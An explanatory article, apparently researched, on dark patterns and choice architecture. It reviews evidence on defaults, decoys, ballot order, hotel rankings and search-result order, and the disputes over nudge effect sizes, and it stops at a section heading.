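# Dark patterns and choice architecture: influence without false claims

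## What choice architecture and dark patterns are

Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including their order, which one is preselected, how many clicks each one takes, and which are left out. Offering a choice always involves some choice architecture, much of which is harmless or helpful. A dark pattern, also called a deceptive pattern, is an interface design that steers users to a choice that serves the designer and that they would probably not otherwise make. Some dark patterns depend on lies, but many contain no false statements.

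An imaginary newspaper's subscription screen lists a year of full access for $120 at the top, then a month of full access for $15, then a year of website access without the app for $118. A box below the plans, labelled "Renew automatically when my plan ends", is already ticked. A wide green button reads "Subscribe", and a link under it in small grey type reads "No thanks". The prices are right, the box does what its label says, and the link works, so a fact-checker would find nothing false on the screen.

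Five of its features can still steer the reader. The ticked box makes renewal the default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. The order puts the publisher's preferred plan where readers look first. The $118 plan is a decoy, an option added to make the $120 plan look good. Hardly anyone would want it, and the publisher does not expect to sell it. The option set, meaning the options the reader sees, leaves out a weekend-only plan that the newspaper sells for $5 a month, but only by phone. Finally, the presentation is asymmetric, because the green button and the grey link under it each take one click, but the button looks like the way to continue while the link looks like small print.

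### Choice architecture, nudge and sludge

The term "choice architecture" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) introduces it with a made-up school cafeteria, whose director finds that children eat more of whatever is at eye level or at either end of the line. She could arrange the food to make the children best off, order it at random, try to reproduce what they would pick on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit. The third option sounds neutral but is hard to define, because if the children's choices depend on the order of the food, there is no choice independent of that order to reproduce. Since the food has to go somewhere, the director is a choice architect whether she likes it or not, as are doctors who describe treatments and officials who lay out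 ballots.

Defaults are nearly as hard to avoid, since some rule must determine what happens when a person does nothing. Thaler and colleagues describe one alternative, required choice, in which every box starts unticked and nobody can continue without ticking one. They also distinguish helpful defaults from self-serving ones. A software installer can use the same ticked box to preselect the regular installation, which helps most users, or promotional email, which helps the vendor.

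In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. They add that it must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Placing fruit at eye level fits this definition, and so does the newspaper's renewal box, because one click removes it. Thaler and Sunstein advised choice architects to help people make choices they themselves would judge better, but their definition doesn't specify whose interests a nudge must serve.

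Thaler (2018) later called the bad cases sludge, or "nudging for evil", in *Nudge, not sludge*, an editorial in *Science*. In Quartz's *sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, he identified its two marks as "friction and bad intentions". Friction is the time, steps or effort needed to choose an option. According to the editorial, sludge can discourage people from doing something good for them, such as claiming a rebate, or draw them into something bad, such as an investment that is too good to be true. Sunstein has since used the word for excessive or unjustified friction in general, which includes many clumsy official forms that nobody designed to cause harm.

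### Dark patterns

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, proposed the term "dark pattern" in a blog post of 8 July 2010. Designers already had a word, antipattern, for bad design that comes from laziness or error. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, wanted one for designs that somebody had crafted with care, and with a solid grasp of psychology, to get people to do things they would not otherwise have done. He was collecting examples for a talk and offered five to start with:

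- airlines that put insurance in the basket unasked
- social networks that make it hard to move content back into private
- mailing lists that demand a long-forgotten password from anyone who wants to unsubscribe
- services that ask for an email login to find the user's friends, then write to those friends in the user's name
- supermarkets that frustrate price comparison by selling goods in different-sized bundles

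Only the messages sent in the user's name involve anything like an untrue statement. Brignull also excluded outright scams, focusing on the techniques of "above-board products and services".

In *Types of deceptive pattern*, on his site deceptive.design, he has since described that early work as a rallying cry with no rigorous classification behind it. The site now lists 18 types, three with "fake" in their names, and extends the definition from apps and websites to AI systems.

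Academics adopted the term but did not agree on its meaning. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) compared 19 definitions from research papers, legislation and regulators' reports. Eight did not mention the designer's role, and ten did not mention benefit or harm. Some definitions did not fit their own examples. Brignull had called dark patterns "tricks", but confirmshaming, where the link to decline an offer reads something like "No thanks, I hate saving money", is hard to call a trick because the user can see what the site is doing. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar observe that several other standard patterns, such as forcing people through an extra step to reach what they came for, "can be entirely truthful with users".

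The most important disagreement over how to define dark patterns is about intent. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, reserve the term for interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) likewise uses intention to separate deceptive patterns from bad design. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, count any design that impairs users' ability to make autonomous and informed choices, whatever the designer intended. Their ontology merges ten earlier taxonomies into 64 types. Its top level consists of five broad strategies, which *Playful but Persuasive* (2025), a study of children's apps, lists as sneaking, obstruction, interface interference, forced action and social engineering.

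Leaving intent out of the definition is practical because an outsider can inspect a screen but not a motive. Sometimes there may be no motive to find. Luguri and Strahilevitz suspect that dark patterns spread because of A/B tests, in which a firm shows different versions of a page to different users and compares the results. A firm that always keeps the version that sells most can end up with a dark pattern that nobody intended. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) uses wording close to the definition at the top of this section, describing interfaces that benefit a service by leading users to decisions they might not otherwise make. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the designer's intent, but it does require guessing what users would have chosen under some other design. The cafeteria example shows how uncertain that guess can be, which is why the definition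 at the top of this section includes the word "probably".

### The 2019 crawl of shopping sites

Most early collections of dark patterns were anecdotes and screenshots. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) searched for dark patterns systematically. They used a commercial classifier to pick out the shops from a ranking of 361,102 popular websites, and kept the 19,455 that were in English. A crawler, a program that browses on its own, found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of those sites. A second crawler then picked a size or colour, added the product to the cart and went on to the checkout, as a customer would, but stopped before buying.

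The team split the resulting pages into about 13 million pieces of text, removed duplicates, and used an algorithm to group similar pieces into 10,277 clusters. One researcher then narrowed these to 1,768 clusters that might contain a dark pattern. Two researchers coded a sample of 200 to check their agreement (Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and one of them coded the rest.

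"Dark Patterns at Scale" reports 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, 11.1 percent of those examined. Popular sites were more likely to have them. Low-stock messages were the most common type, with 632 instances, followed by 393 countdown timers and 313 notices about what other shoppers were doing.

The researchers checked which of these were false by having the crawler return every four hours for five days. Of the 393 timers, 157 either restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer was still available. On the fashion site justfab.com, nothing changed when a 60-minute countdown ended. The researchers found in the page code that 29 activity notices had fabricated or misleading content, often from a random number generator, and that 17 low-stock messages used invented figures, most of which fell on a fixed schedule. In all, Mathur and colleagues counted 234 deceptive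 instances on 183 sites. They also identified 22 outside companies that supply shops with ready-made activity notices. One of them, Boost, had a web page titled "Fake it till you make it" about its fake orders.

The study describes each type of pattern by five attributes, and one pattern can have several. A design is asymmetric if it puts unequal burdens on the options, for example when the button to accept cookies is prominent and the opt-out is on another page. It is covert if users cannot see how it influences them; the decoy is the standard example. It is deceptive if it induces a false belief through a false statement, a misleading statement or an omission. It hides information if it obscures or delays something the user needs, such as a charge that appears only at the last step. It is restrictive if it limits users' choices, for example when a shop lets members join online but leave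 only by phone. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar later added a sixth attribute, disparate treatment, for designs that disadvantage one group of users relative to another, such as games in which paying players can skip the hard parts.

The 11.1 percent figure is a lower bound, because the method analysed text and so mostly missed designers' use of colour, size and position, and it covered only product, cart and checkout pages. A study of the 200 most popular Android apps, which Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar cite, found at least one dark pattern in more than 95 percent of them. The gap is probably due more to what each method could detect than to shopping sites being more honest. Newer audits try to detect more by using software that can click through a whole procedure. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) sent browser agents based on language models through the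 data-request procedures on data brokers' websites, because some patterns appear only over several steps.

### With and without a false claim

A false claim is an untrue statement in words or numbers. The 2019 study's term "deceptive" is broader, because it also covers omissions and true statements that mislead. The table sorts some well-known patterns by whether they contain a false claim, with the counts from the crawl.

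| Pattern | What the user meets | Instances in the crawl | False claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake countdown | A timer runs out and the offer still stands | 157 of 393 timers | Yes |
| Invented scarcity | A script makes up the number left in stock | 17 of 632 low-stock messages | Yes |
| Invented activity | A notice reports purchases that did not happen | 29 of 313 activity notices | Yes |
| Preselection and other upselling | The largest bouquet comes already selected | 67 | No |
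| Confirmshaming | The link to decline is an insult to the person clicking it | 169 | No |
| Unequal buttons and other visual steering | The way to refuse is grey and looks disabled, though it works | 25 | Sometimes |
| Obstruction | Joining takes a click, cancelling takes a phone call | 31 | No |
| Forced enrollment | One box covers both the terms of use and marketing email | 6 | No |

The counts don't establish which kind is more common on the web. More than four fifths of the 1,818 patterns are messages about deadlines, stock or other shoppers, the kind of pattern a text search would find. The count of proven falsehoods is also too low, because the researchers could not check notices generated by a shop's own server, and they excluded stock figures that never changed.

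Claims of urgency and scarcity can be true or false. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Types of dark patterns* defines urgency as pressure from a "real or fake" limit on a deal, and a shop that has three coats left can truthfully say so. You therefore often can't tell from a pattern's name whether it involves a false claim.

From here on, the subject is steering without a false claim, which a ban on lying does not cover. Enforcing such a ban means comparing statements with the facts and demanding corrections when they disagree. That works on a fake timer, but not on a preselected box, a list order or a grey link, because there is no sentence to correct. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining dark pattern*, locates the manipulation in the structure of the screen. Even when a company obeys the ban, the pressure on customers can remain. Justfab.com could have made its countdown honest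 by ending the offer after 60 minutes, and customers would have felt just as hurried.

A stricter honesty rule that also forbids misleading omissions would catch the charge that appears at the last step, and perhaps the newspaper's unlisted weekend plan. (EU and US law also go beyond a ban on lying.) The rule would not cover the order of the three plans or the colour of a button, since neither omits anything. The ticked box is a harder case. Thaler and colleagues note that people are more likely to keep a default if it is presented, even implicitly, as the normal or recommended choice. One could argue, then, that a self-serving default amounts to bad advice, though the publisher could truthfully reply that it never gave any advice.

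## Defaults: why people keep the preselected option

People may keep a default because they take it as advice, because switching takes effort, or because they are reluctant to give something up. Researchers have tested all three explanations. Experiments can test, for example, whether readers take a newspaper's ticked renewal box as advice.

The best-known evidence concerns organ donation. In 2003 the decision researchers Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported an online experiment with 161 people. One group imagined that they had just moved to a state where people are donors only if they sign up (opt-in). Another imagined a state where everybody is a donor unless they object (opt-out). Both groups could confirm or change their status with a click, and a third group had to choose with no default. In the opt-in group 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent in the opt-out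 group and 79 percent in the group with no default.

Compared with the 79 percent who agreed to donate when there was no default, making donation the default hardly changed the number who agreed, while making non-donation the default roughly halved it. So in this experiment, the default had a large effect only when it differed from what most people would have chosen without one.

### Effort, implied recommendation and loss

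Keeping a default takes no work. Switching may mean filling in a form, finding a stamp or, harder for many people, working out what they want. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, switching took only one click, yet a gap of 40 percentage points remained. Physical effort therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may well add to the effect where switching is laborious.

Mental effort is harder to isolate, but decision time offers some evidence. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. Defaults that favoured acting, such as donating, had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. This fits the idea that people use defaults to avoid mental effort, although people in a hurry may also be more willing to treat the default as a recommendation.

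An implied recommendation is unstated advice that people read into a default. In McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), people playing policymakers tended to choose the organ-donation default that matched their own attitude, and people who knew only which default the policymakers had chosen inferred those attitudes from it. The inference is often sensible, because the choice of default reveals something about what the person who set it thinks best. Relying on it serves people well when that person has their interests in mind, but a firm with a self-serving default benefits from the same habit.

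*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a preregistered replication, meaning the researchers fixed their plan in advance. They asked 602 Americans about the same kind of policy and added a group that saw no default. That group still formed a view of the policymakers' attitudes, and participants saw a non-enrollment default as more like having no default than an enrollment default was. People seem to treat not being enrolled as the ordinary state of affairs, and to notice a policymaker's opinion mainly when the default is to act.

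The third explanation is that people treat the default as something they already have, so they see switching as giving up its advantages to gain those of the alternative. Losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains, which makes people more likely to keep the default.

In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2010), Dinner, Johnson and colleagues looked for all three causes in one decision. Participants imagined that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted 18 light bulbs, either incandescent ones costing $9 in total or efficient compact fluorescents costing $54. The contractor offered to swap them for the other type without charging for labour. Among 190 people, 43.8 percent chose incandescent bulbs when those were already fitted, compared with 20.2 percent when fluorescents were.

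Before choosing, participants wrote down their thoughts. They tended to list the installed bulb's advantages earlier and in greater number. Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, which holds that people weigh a choice by asking themselves a series of questions, and that the answers to early questions make later answers harder to recall. On this account, the default works as a reference point because it determines which question people ask first.

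To test whether the order of thoughts affects the choice, the team dictated that order in another experiment, with 126 people. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when participants had to begin with the case for the installed bulb, but by a statistically insignificant 7 points when they had to begin with the case for the other bulb. With only about 30 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could not show whether the effect had disappeared or only shrunk.

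Effort and implied recommendation were poor predictors of who kept the default in these experiments. People who decided quickly kept it about as often as people who decided slowly, which seems to conflict with the findings of White and colleagues. The evidence against implied recommendation is weak, because Dinner and colleagues measured it by asking people whether they had chosen as they did because the contractor seemed to want it, and people can follow a hint without noticing it. Dinner and colleagues still expect all three causes to matter, in proportions that vary with the situation.

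*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) examined three reasons people keep defaults, using 58 datasets from studies that compared opt-in with opt-out. Two trained coders judged how far each study's design would make the default look like a recommendation, feel like the status quo or be easier to keep. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like a recommendation or felt like the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, but the coders were guessing what participants were thinking, and few of the studies varied ease much. Governments do change how easy it is to opt out. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

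Jachimowicz and colleagues cite earlier work in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. The effort of changing a default would not by itself explain this difference, since a form takes as long to fill in whether or not you trust its author.

### Pensions: enrolment and final savings

A 401(k) is a US workplace retirement plan in which employees save part of their salary and many employers add a matching contribution. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees who joined a company before and after it began to enrol new staff automatically. Participation among new employees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, a summary from Madrian's business school.

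A substantial share of the employees enrolled automatically also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had preselected, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. Many who kept these defaults missed out on part of the employer's match. Madrian and Shea think people kept them partly out of inertia and partly because they took them as advice, so even here the effort of switching was probably not the only cause.

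Automatic enrolment doesn't necessarily make people save more over a working life, because people without it often join later. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reports that at one company, about 25 percent of workers who started before automatic enrolment were participating after one month, and about 80 percent were participating by month 20.

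Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tried to measure the effect that remains after such catching up. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The policies covered only new staff, so they could compare 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. When they extrapolated from employees' first year in the job, much as the early studies did, they estimated an average effect of 2.6 percentage points of income. With a full accounting, the estimate fell to 0.6 points, 77 percent less.

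Catching up accounts for part of the difference. Many employees also rejected the automatic increases. Across a larger group of 21 firms, only 43 percent accepted the first increase, while earlier research had suggested about 85 percent. Others left their jobs before the employer's matching contributions fully belonged to them, and departing employees withdrew 42 percent of their balances in cash.

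*The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, treated the result as another case of the "Edlin factor", the discount that readers should apply to published effects. The discount is unusual here because it comes from later decisions and job changes, which wore away most of the gain after the default changed enrolment. Nothing in the work of Choi and colleagues suggests that the early studies miscounted who enrolled. Nine firms is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people who leave will behave the same way at their next employer, but other data show similar losses. In a set of more than 2 million plan participants that Choi and colleagues cite, 40 percent of departing workers cashed out everything.

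Employees also resist a default contribution rate that is too high. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a plan with a far higher default than earlier research had covered. A year after joining, only 25 percent of employees had kept the default rate.

### Organ donation: consent and donations

Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent rates for organ donation across European countries. In the four opt-in countries, between 4 and 28 percent of people counted as consenting to donate. In the opt-out countries, the rate was about 86 percent at its lowest and usually above 99 percent.

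In an opt-out country, the chart's figure includes everyone who has not objected, whether or not they have ever thought about donation. This makes the chart easy to misread. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely has described it as showing how many people are willing to donate, and Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, objects to readings of this kind.

The difference in actual donations is much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein analysed donations from 1991 to 2001, adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion. They estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, an increase of 16 percent. Another team, using 1999 data and more countries from Eastern Europe, estimated an increase of 56 percent. Both studies compare countries that chose their own laws, and those with opt-out may differ in other ways that raise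 donation. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health-care infrastructure that organ procurement needs.

Even after a person consents to donate, a hospital has to identify them as a suitable donor, and relatives may object. Active registration may help at that point. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where people have to opt in. Among medically suitable potential donors, organ recovery rates were 32 to 44 percentage points higher for those who had registered. Registration may not explain the whole gap, because registered people may also have more willing families. Still, registering gives relatives and doctors better evidence of a person's wishes than not opting out does.

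### The dispute over the average effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average default effect of 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68) between opt-out and opt-in groups, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no outcome. How much to trust such an average depends largely on publication bias.

Suppose twenty teams test a reminder that does nothing. By luck, one of them gets a statistically significant result and publishes it, while the other nineteen don't publish theirs. Anyone who reads the journals will conclude that the reminder works. Small studies make the problem worse, because their estimates vary widely and only the large estimates reach statistical significance. The published effects are then too large even for interventions that do work.

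The argument over nudges began with a meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues (2022), which pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on every kind of nudge and found an average of *d* = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined several statistical models of how results go missing from the published record, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data best, and the average fell to 0.04. Szászi and colleagues got 0.01 with a different correction for publication bias.

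In their main analysis, Maier and colleagues found the data about equally compatible with an average effect of zero and with some average effect, so "no evidence" here does not mean evidence of no effect. They also found strong signs that the effect differs from one nudge to another, and acknowledged that some nudges might work.

*Meaningless Means #1* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2022) argued that neither 0.43 nor zero is meaningful. The largest food effect in the data, *d* = 3.08, came from a cafeteria study in which people ate more pasta when the staff served them more pasta. The smallest came from moving vegetarian dishes to their own part of a menu. A restaurant could not use the average of the two to decide what to do. Simmons and colleagues also suggested that publication bias can make the average effect look too small, since researchers may not bother to test defaults whose effects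 everyone already expects.

A newer reanalysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), disputes the correction itself. It notes that 91 percent of the published estimates are positive. The models used to correct them assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies that many harmful nudges went unpublished. The same data could arise without these hidden failures if most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones, and the data alone cannot show which explanation is right. Using a method that drops the bell curve assumption and includes only positive results, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. The criticism of the bell curve is a good one, but the 0.37 is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average that excludes negative results will be positive almost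 regardless of the true effect.

To avoid missing unpublished results, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the complete records of two US "nudge units", teams that run behavioural trials for government agencies. In 126 of the units' trials, covering more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. The median academic nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, against 10,006 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that an academic trial with no significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being published. In their working paper, they found that publication bias could explain the whole gap, but in the published version they put its share at about 70 percent.

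This comparison is of little use for judging defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left them out. Only one of the government trials changed a default, since nudge units rarely have the power to do so. DellaVigna and Linos also define defaults strictly in their supplement. Booking someone a flu-shot appointment doesn't count, because a person who does nothing will still go unvaccinated. Including the trials that met this definition barely changed the overall result, as one would expect with so few of them.

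Maier and colleagues did not estimate defaults separately either. Their closest category, "structure", covers changes to how options are arranged, including defaults. The average effect in this category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. Both intervals run from zero to nearly half a standard deviation. With the most precise estimates, the data favoured an average effect over none by about three to one, which Maier and colleagues do not treat as decisive.

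Among studies of defaults alone, Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated the average effect. One of their tests suggested that studies with large effects were missing, though such tests are unreliable when effects vary as much as these do. The pension research is less vulnerable to bias of this kind because Choi and colleagues studied more than 118,000 employees, too many for chance to make a trivial difference look large. The finding that automatic enrolment puts many more people into a plan is about as secure as any in this literature, even if the final gain in savings is small.

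The 27-point average still poorly predicts the effect of any particular default. Of the 58 datasets, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed none, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Default effects were somewhat weaker in environmental decisions. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found no evidence that behavioural interventions on climate in general had an effect after correcting for publication bias. Defaults worked best in decisions about buying products and services, which include the newspaper's ticked renewal box.

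## Order and position in ballots, search results and menus

The order of a list can steer people even when nothing on it is preselected. The position effect is how much an option's place in the list, by itself, changes how often people choose it. This effect can rarely be seen in raw data, because whoever makes a list usually has a reason for putting some options first. Expedia tries to put the hotels that customers are most likely to want at the top, and until 1975 California put incumbents first in most statewide elections. If the top option does well, either its place or its quality could explain why.

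### Separating position from quality

Suppose a travel site always lists Hotel A above Hotel B, and 12 percent of visitors click on A while 4 percent click on B. The site then randomizes the order for each visitor. Now 12 percent click on A when it is on top and 9 percent when it is below, compared with 7 and 4 percent for B. The position effect is therefore 3 percentage points for each hotel. The other 5 points of the original 8-point gap arose because visitors like A better.

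Alphabetical order doesn't solve the problem, even though it looks neutral. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, Miller and Krosnick (1998) point out that people tend to like their own initials and that surnames cluster early in the alphabet. In the telephone book for Columbus, Ohio, names from the first half of the alphabet filled 655 pages and those from the second half filled 374. A candidate called Adams might therefore beat one called Young even if ballot order had no effect.

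Shuffling the names for every voter would be difficult, so some states rotate them instead. Each precinct gets the previous precinct's list with the top name moved to the bottom, until each candidate has headed the ballot in an equal share of precincts. This works nearly as well as random order if the precincts that get different lists are otherwise alike. Miller and Krosnick checked this for three Ohio counties with 159 comparisons of turnout and registration. Only two of the comparisons showed a significant difference, fewer than the about eight expected by chance.

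### Ballots

Miller and Krosnick analysed 118 contested races from 1992 in those three counties, the largest in Ohio. Order made a statistically significant difference in 57 of them, and 89 percent of the significant effects favoured names near the top. On average, these effects gave a candidate 2.33 percentage points more of the vote when listed first than when listed last. That figure overstates the typical gain because it excludes effects too small to reach significance.

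Order mattered more when the ballot did not show the candidates' parties and when local newspapers had given the race little coverage. The evidence that it mattered more when no incumbent was running was weaker. In the presidential race, moving George H. W. Bush or Bill Clinton from last place to first changed his vote by less than half a percentage point in every county, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

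A later analysis by Krosnick and two colleagues seemed to show a much larger effect on a presidential race. In California in 2000, George W. Bush did more than 9 points better in districts where he was first on the ballot than where he was last. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, traced this gap to how California orders the names. Before each election, officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random, and that order determines how names are listed in the first of 80 assembly districts. The names then rotate through the other 79, which run roughly from north to south.

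With only one draw per election, luck can put a candidate at the top of the ballot in districts that already favor them. There were seven candidates in 2000, so Bush came first in only 11 or 12 districts. When Ho and Imai plotted Republican registration by Bush's place on the ballot, they found almost the same pattern as for his votes, even though ballot order could not have affected earlier registration. Comparing first place with all other places, which uses every district, reduced his apparent gain to about 1 point. Testing seven candidates separately at the 10 percent significance level also gives about a 52 percent chance of at least one false positive.

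To average out such luck, Ho and Imai pooled results for 473 candidates from 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. The table gives the average gain from being first on the ballot, in percentage points. For party primaries, the gain is measured as a share of that party's vote.

| Candidates | General election | Primary |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
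| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

This is probably because a party label gives voters an easy way to choose. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help. The nonpartisan figures come from a single office, superintendent of education, and may reflect its obscurity as much as the missing labels. The near-zero figures for the two main parties in general elections have a margin of error of about a point, so a small effect is possible. *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, which covers 402 candidates in 76 statewide California races, reports a small effect whichever method of analysis is used.

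A gain of 2 points can change the result only in a close race, but primaries are often close. In 7 of the 59 primaries that Ho and Imai checked, the runner-up's gain from being listed first might have exceeded the winner's margin. In *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (2004), Koppell and Steen found that candidates in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary did best when listed first in 71 of 79 contests, and that the advantage exceeded the winner's margin in seven.

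These comparisons don't show how often order changes the result, because the candidate listed first may not have won. Meredith and Salant (2013), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, counted winners directly in 7,846 California elections for city councils, school boards and community college boards. These elections use the same lottery but do not rotate the names, so the same candidate is first on every ballot. In 523 of the races, five candidates competed for two seats. If order had no effect, each ballot position should have produced about 209 winners. The actual numbers, from the first position to the fifth, were 247, 213, 200, 174 and 212.

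Across all the races, candidates listed first won 55.1 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50.3 percent. This means they won about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise have lost. The advantage was larger in races with more candidates, and it came mostly at the expense of those in the middle of the list. It was about the same whether or not the election coincided with a statewide one, so the cause was probably not uninformed voters who had turned out for bigger races. Candidates who won from first place were also more likely than other winners to lose the next election, which suggests that some of them were weaker candidates.

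The usual explanation for such results is satisficing, which means settling for the first option that seems good enough. Meredith and Salant tested it using races with several seats. A voter with two or more votes still has one left at the second name, so if voters satisfice, the first two candidates should do equally well. But the first won about 7 percentage points more often than the second. Some voters may not realise they have more than one vote, but in a sample of ballots from a school board race with three votes, two thirds of those who voted in the race used all three. Satisficing may well contribute, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

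### Hotel listings

Online shops can randomise order far more easily than election officials can. Expedia did so in an experiment that Ursu analysed in her dissertation, *The Power of Rankings* (2016), and in a 2018 journal article. Her data cover 166,036 hotel searches over eight months. About a third of the searches listed hotels in random order, and the rest used Expedia's usual ranking.

In the randomly ordered lists, each step down the page lowered a hotel's click rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Hotels in the top five places had click rates about 6 percentage points higher than those below twentieth. But once customers had opened a hotel's page, its position in the list made no detectable difference to whether they booked. Being near the top still brought a hotel more bookings overall, because more people looked at it.

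Under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top were booked more often per click. The random lists show that this was because Expedia had put better hotels there, not because a high position makes a hotel more appealing after people have read about it. Ursu estimates that moving a hotel down one place has the same effect as raising its price by $2.64, while earlier studies without random order gave estimates as high as $35. Her data include only searches with at least one click, so they leave out people who gave up without clicking.

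Customers might click near the top because they take the order as advice, or because looking further down takes effort. To separate these explanations, Ursu used Expedia's practice of often inserting an advert for an unnamed discounted hotel in fifth place. The advert pushes the hotel that would have been fifth down to sixth without changing its rank among the hotels. Customers clicked on the displaced hotel less often. Since the advert gave them no reason to think worse of that hotel, Ursu concludes that order works mainly through the effort of searching. The comparison can't rule out that the advert also distracted people from whatever came after it.

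The order of results can also help customers. In Ursu's simulations, listing hotels by their estimated value to the customer nearly doubled the benefit customers got from Expedia and raised its revenue.

### Search results and opinions

The top three results on a search engine get more than half of all clicks, according to figures cited in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*. These raw figures combine the effects of position and quality. In a 2007 eye-tracking experiment, Bing Pan and colleagues separated the two by changing the order of Google's results before college students saw them. The students still favoured links near the top, even when their descriptions showed that the links were less relevant. When the order was poor, the students examined the page more carefully but made worse choices. Pan and colleagues took this as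 a sign of trust in Google. If so, a search ranking acts as an implied recommendation, much like a default.

The claim that order can also change what people believe is more controversial. Epstein and Robertson (2015) ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants said which candidate they preferred, researched the candidates on a mock search engine, and stated their preference again. Some saw pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw pages favouring a rival first. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* reports that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more, and that the bias can be disguised so that nobody notices.

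The 20 percent is the percentage increase in the number of people who prefer the favoured candidate, as *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a related study of the order of YouTube videos, explains. If 50 out of 100 people prefer a candidate before the search and 60 do afterwards, the increase is 20 percent, or 10 percentage points. AlgorithmWatch's *Watching the watchers* adds that Epstein and Robertson summed the effects of favouring each candidate, though a real search engine could favour only one at a time. It puts the effects of favouring one candidate in the most realistic study at 2 to 4 percent, which could still decide a close election. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that shifts in a laboratory usually don't last and that search engines play only a small part in forming public opinion.

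The basic finding has held up in repeat experiments, though Epstein took part in the two described here. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested 3,600 people from 39 countries and found a shift of 39 percent on the same kind of measure (*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, 2018). Epstein and Li extended the work to topics other than elections (*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, 2024). They also note that in one of the original experiments, the 8.6 percent of participants who noticed the bias shifted even further than the rest.

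None of this establishes that people give more weight to a page because it ranks higher. In the original experiments, most of the results on the first page supported one candidate, so anyone who stopped there had read mainly one side. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) removed that imbalance in a preregistered study, *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They showed people with mild opinions on debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist, ten results that were balanced overall. Some participants saw one side's pages mostly near the top, and others saw the two sides more evenly mixed.

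Most participants changed their attitudes somewhat, but the order of the results made no detectable difference. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the pages they had opened. This fits well with Ursu's hotel study, where position affected what customers looked at but had no visible effect on their judgment afterwards. Order can still matter outside an experiment, because people seldom go beyond the first page of results, so a search engine's ranking largely determines what they read.

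### When the first, last or middle place wins

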